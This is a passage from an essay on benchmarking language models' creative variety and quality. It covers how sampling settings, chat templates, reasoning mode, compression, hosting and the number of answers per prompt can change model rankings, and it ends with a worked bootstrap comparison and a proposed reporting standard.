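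Some evidence suggests that temperature seldom changes rankings. When Guo and colleagues varied the temperature for six models, the order by variety stayed mostly stable. *GYROval* (2026), a multiple-choice test of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended temperatures for eleven models and found no significant differences. But Guo and colleagues changed the temperature of all six models together, and temperature has less room to affect a multiple-choice answer than a story. Switching from shared settings to defaults is riskier because it can change one model's settings and leave its rival's the same.

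A team that includes closed models may have to use the defaults, because some of those models reject all other settings.

### Template, system prompt and wording

Changing only the chat template can change how models rank. The table shows how varied the short stories from Yun and colleagues' five models were, measured by the average distance in meaning between a model's answers, with each model's rank in brackets.

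| Model | With the chat template | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.39 (1) | 0.56 (1) |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 (2) | 0.37 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 (3) | 0.47 (2) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 (4) | 0.38 (3) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 (5) | 0.37 (4) |

Phi-3.5 falls from second place to last. The bottom three are nearly tied without the template, but Mistral clearly overtakes Phi-3.5. The template can also change what the texts are about. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the plain request produced items on sport, health, politics and other topics, while the templated request produced mostly science.

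Moving an instruction into the system prompt can have a similar effect. In the list-writing test from *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, this change turned GPT-4o's narrow lead over Llama 8B into a loss.

Haase and colleagues measured how much a prompt's wording matters by giving 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and collecting 100 answers from each model to each version. The versions included a creative persona, a worked example, warnings against generic ideas and random typing errors. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea. The choice of model explained 41% of the variation in originality and the wording explained 36%. Another 12% came from particular models responding unusually well or badly to particular wordings. Only that 12% can change how the models rank, because a wording that lifts every model equally doesn't affect their order.

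All ten versions asked about the same object, so the study probably understates how much rankings change between kinds of request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that a different model came first on each of its three question sets.

How a user delivers the request also matters. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 160 story briefs, given either all at once or one requirement at a time over five to nine turns. The score combines how well a story meets the brief with how coherent it is. When the brief arrived in pieces, Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its all-at-once score and Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%. The order of the six models did not change, but Gemma's lead over second-placed Qwen 3.5 9B grew from 0.10 to 0.18, while Qwen's lead over gpt-oss-20B shrank from 0.03 to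 under 0.01.

### Length

Chat models tend to write longer answers than base models, partly because raters often prefer longer ones. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that this can make chat models look less varied than they are, because variety scores based on word sequences fall as texts get longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also found that these scores fall with length in news summaries, though length had little effect on self-BLEU.

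Longer text often scores higher on quality. In Haase and colleagues' data, the correlation between an idea's length and its originality score was 0.35, so length would account for about 12% of the variation in those scores. Adjusting for length did not change the ranking of the models.

Adjusting for length is harder when a model judge gives the scores. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* argues that nobody can reliably correct a judge's score for length afterwards, so its researchers controlled length during training, with a penalty that kept stories close to the original model's average. A team comparing finished models can't do that. It can cut every text to the same length, as EQ-Bench does, but then the judge may not see the ending. It can ask for a set number of words, but that partly tests how well each model follows instructions. Asking for a length and publishing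 each model's average length beside its score seems the best compromise, because readers can then see whether the wordier model won.

### Reasoning on or off

Reasoning before answering improves writing scores much less than mathematics scores. In *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), switching reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, and from 86.8 to 96.4 on a mathematics test.

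Even a small gain from reasoning can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. On WritingBench, the 30B version of Qwen3 scored 78.2 without reasoning and 79.1 with it, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 78.8 without reasoning. Qwen3 therefore ranks above or below DeepSeek's non-reasoning score depending on whether it uses reasoning, although gaps this small may be noise.

Reasoning changes the number of ideas more than their quality. In Haase and colleagues' test, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B scored 3.4% higher for originality than the ordinary version but listed 38% fewer ideas, an average of 30 instead of 48. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on whether a benchmark rewards the number of ideas or averages their originality.

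Model judges can exaggerate the difference between two models' stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students and a group of model judges compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a newer reasoning model and one from an older model. The model judges scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 pairs, while the students preferred it in 55% of their votes. For DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek V3, the model judges chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, but the students chose it only 43% of the time. The model judges tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, which the reasoning models wrote. The study used only one story per model and premise, so some results may be due to chance.

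Turning reasoning off does not guarantee a comparison without reasoning either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models with a reasoning switch only partly stop reasoning when it is switched off. On a hard mathematics test, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,100 tokens per problem with reasoning off, compared with 11,400 with it on.

### Compressed weights and hosting

Many people compress open-weight models to fit on cheaper hardware, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (Kurtskhalia, 2026) tested whether it reduces variety, using three sizes of Qwen3. The models were given 96 car-buying scenarios that named no brand, and they recommended a brand 20 times for each scenario.

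For the 8B model, compression raised the chance that two answers to the same scenario named the same brand from 77.6% to 82.7%, which lowered the effective number of brands from about 1.29 to 1.21. The typical scenario didn't change, but a minority changed a lot. For a flat-dweller who could charge only at public stations, the full model suggested Tesla 13 times, Renault three times, and Nissan and Hyundai twice each, while the compressed model suggested Tesla all 20 times.

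Compression had no clear effect on which brand the 14B and 32B models chose, although it made them use more dashes on another set of prompts. So a team that compresses only the small models in this family would underrate their variety. Guo and colleagues compared stories with different openings and found that compressing Qwen 2.5 made vocabulary and sentence structure less varied but did not change the variety of meaning.

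Teams that rent a model instead of running it may not know which version they have. According to *Token Arena* (2026), 20 or more companies commonly serve the same open weights, often in several versions and sometimes without disclosing the compression. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services running four Llama models with answers from Meta's own weights. Eleven of the services produced a different distribution of answers.

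The serving software matters too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points lower on GSM8K when it ran on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, than on the reference software. The models ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 comparisons, which the paper attributes to the large gaps between the models. Willison describes how Microsoft's hosted version of gpt-oss-120B scored badly because its old software ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium level.

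Moonshot AI had similar trouble with its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many odd benchmark scores came from people using the wrong sampling settings, and that scores also varied widely between hosts. The company now publishes tests that check a host's settings before its accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns tasks with right answers. The size of the effect on stories is unknown, but a fault that changes which tokens a model draws could easily change its stories too.

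### One answer per prompt

Random sampling also adds noise. In Haase and colleagues' data, differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of that in the number of ideas.

If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, these shares suggest that a test using one answer to one prompt would put two randomly chosen models in the wrong order of originality about 20% of the time. Collecting 100 answers to that prompt lowers the figure only to 16%, because one of the models may happen to do better on that prompt. Collecting one answer to each of ten prompts lowers it to 7%.

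Extra prompts are therefore more useful than extra answers for ranking models by quality. But testing whether a model repeats itself requires more than one answer per prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who built NoveltyBench, examined 67 benchmark papers from two leading conferences and found that over 90% scored only a single answer or the best of several. Such tests give developers no reason to make their models more varied.

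Gwern proposed a set of automatic tests in which sameness would cost a model points:

| Proposed test | What happens | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone Game | The model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, and repeats | Two expansions in a row soon match |
| Camel's Back | The model edits a text again and again in random ways | It soon stops changing the text or ruins it |
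| Quilting | The model picks some of a set of shuffled fragments and writes a story from them | It keeps choosing the same fragments |
| Odd One Out | The model sees several examples and writes something as different as possible | The result resembles the examples |
| Shaggy Dog | The model writes a story with no point, and other models explain its moral | The explanations agree |
| Star Chameleon | Models finish one another's texts, and judges look for the original author | The judges spot the imitator |

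Shaggy Dog targets the tidy morals that Russell and colleagues found in models' stories. An ordinary quality score may even reward those morals. Star Chameleon would penalise a model that can write only in its own style.

These ideas have no results yet, and a model could score well on some of them without being creative. A model at a high temperature would almost never repeat itself exactly, so the Telephone Game could measure temperature instead. Gwern suggests comparing meaning if exact matches don't work. A model that picked fragments at random would do well at Quilting even if its stories were poor. Camel's Back avoids this problem by having a judge check quality after every edit. Gwern also suggests using estimation problems, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago, where a program could discard wildly wrong answers and then score how varied the rest are.

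### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A team compares models A and B on 50 prompts, 30 for stories and 20 for slogans. Each model answers every prompt ten times. The team records the average quality on a scale of 1 to 10, the number of distinct answers out of ten, and NoveltyBench's utility score with a patience of 0.8. To simplify the arithmetic, the example assumes that all of a model's answers to a prompt have the same quality and that its distinct answers come before any repeats.

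The shared settings are a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded. These are also A's defaults, so A's results are the same in both runs. B's developer recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, settings that make B's answers a little better and much less varied.

| Settings | Model | Quality | Distinct, stories | Distinct, slogans | Utility, stories | Utility, slogans | Utility, all prompts |
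|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | 8.0 | 3 | 3 | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| | B | 6.0 | 7 | 4 | 5.31 | 3.97 | 4.77 |
| Defaults | A | 8.0 | 3 | 3 | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| | B | 6.5 | 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 2.62 | 3.63 |

B wins by 0.40 at the shared settings and loses by 0.75 at the defaults. Both teams could use the same judge and prompts, and both results would be correct. The first result measures what the weights can do under a given setting, while the second measures what a user gets without changing anything. A benchmark that scored one answer per prompt would rank A first under both settings.

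The mix of genres also matters. At the shared settings, A does better on slogans and B on stories. If fewer than about 30% of the prompts asked for stories, A would win overall at those settings too.

To estimate the uncertainty, the team can resample the prompts, a method called the bootstrap:

1. For each prompt, subtract A's utility from B's.
2. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
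3. Average the differences for the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

At the shared settings, most draws contain between 23 and 37 story prompts, and B's lead ranges from 0.21 to 0.59. At the defaults, A's lead ranges from 0.51 to 0.98. Neither range includes zero, so chance in which prompts were drawn doesn't explain either result. With six story prompts and four slogan prompts, B's average lead at the shared settings would still be 0.40, but the range would be about 0 to 0.80, so the team could no longer be confident that B was ahead. Real prompts would also differ within each genre, which would widen all these ranges.

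The team has to resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's ten answers together. Answers to one prompt tend to score alike, so 500 answers to 50 prompts contain much less information than 500 answers to different prompts. If the ten answers to a prompt always had the same quality, treating them as independent would make the range for quality about three times too narrow. Nik Khah and Bahreini resampled whole prompts for this reason, and Singh, Eyasir and colleagues resampled whole story briefs 10,000 times.

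Resampling accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from which prompts were chosen. Both ranges in the example look convincing, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that another reasonable choice of settings reverses the result.

### What a standard could fix

A standard could require teams to publish everything that affects the text: the temperature and other sampling settings, the chat template and system prompt, the exact requests, the reasoning mode, the average answer length, the compression and the host. Running each model at both shared and default settings would double the number of runs, but it would show whether the models' ranking depends on the settings. Ten answers per prompt would be enough to reveal heavy repetition, but not to estimate how common a rare idea is.

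A standard could also include answers to the same prompts from a larger and more diverse group of people than NoveltyBench's eight writers, because three distinct answers in ten is a poor result only if people give more.

Agreement about quality is harder to standardise. Repeating a judgement helps when a judge is inconsistent. When *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times on the same 20 problem-solving cases, the model gave the same verdict all three times in only 40% of them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) had a model judge each comparison of creative texts seven times, and notes that this averages out random variation but not genuine disagreement about which text is better. The seven students who compared stories by reasoning and older models agreed with one another on 53.8% of their judgements, when guessing would give 50%, so the average of their votes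 doesn't describe a shared taste.

The purpose of the text also has to come from outside the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want. In their example, one person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy would probably give the same answer each time, but a crowd would name many cars. In the worked comparison, the patience of 0.8 represents the purpose. B wins at the shared settings only if patience is above about 0.72, which corresponds to a user who reads between three and four of the ten answers on average. Someone who wants a single slogan should choose A, and a novelist browsing many story ideas should probably choose B and raise its temperature above the default.
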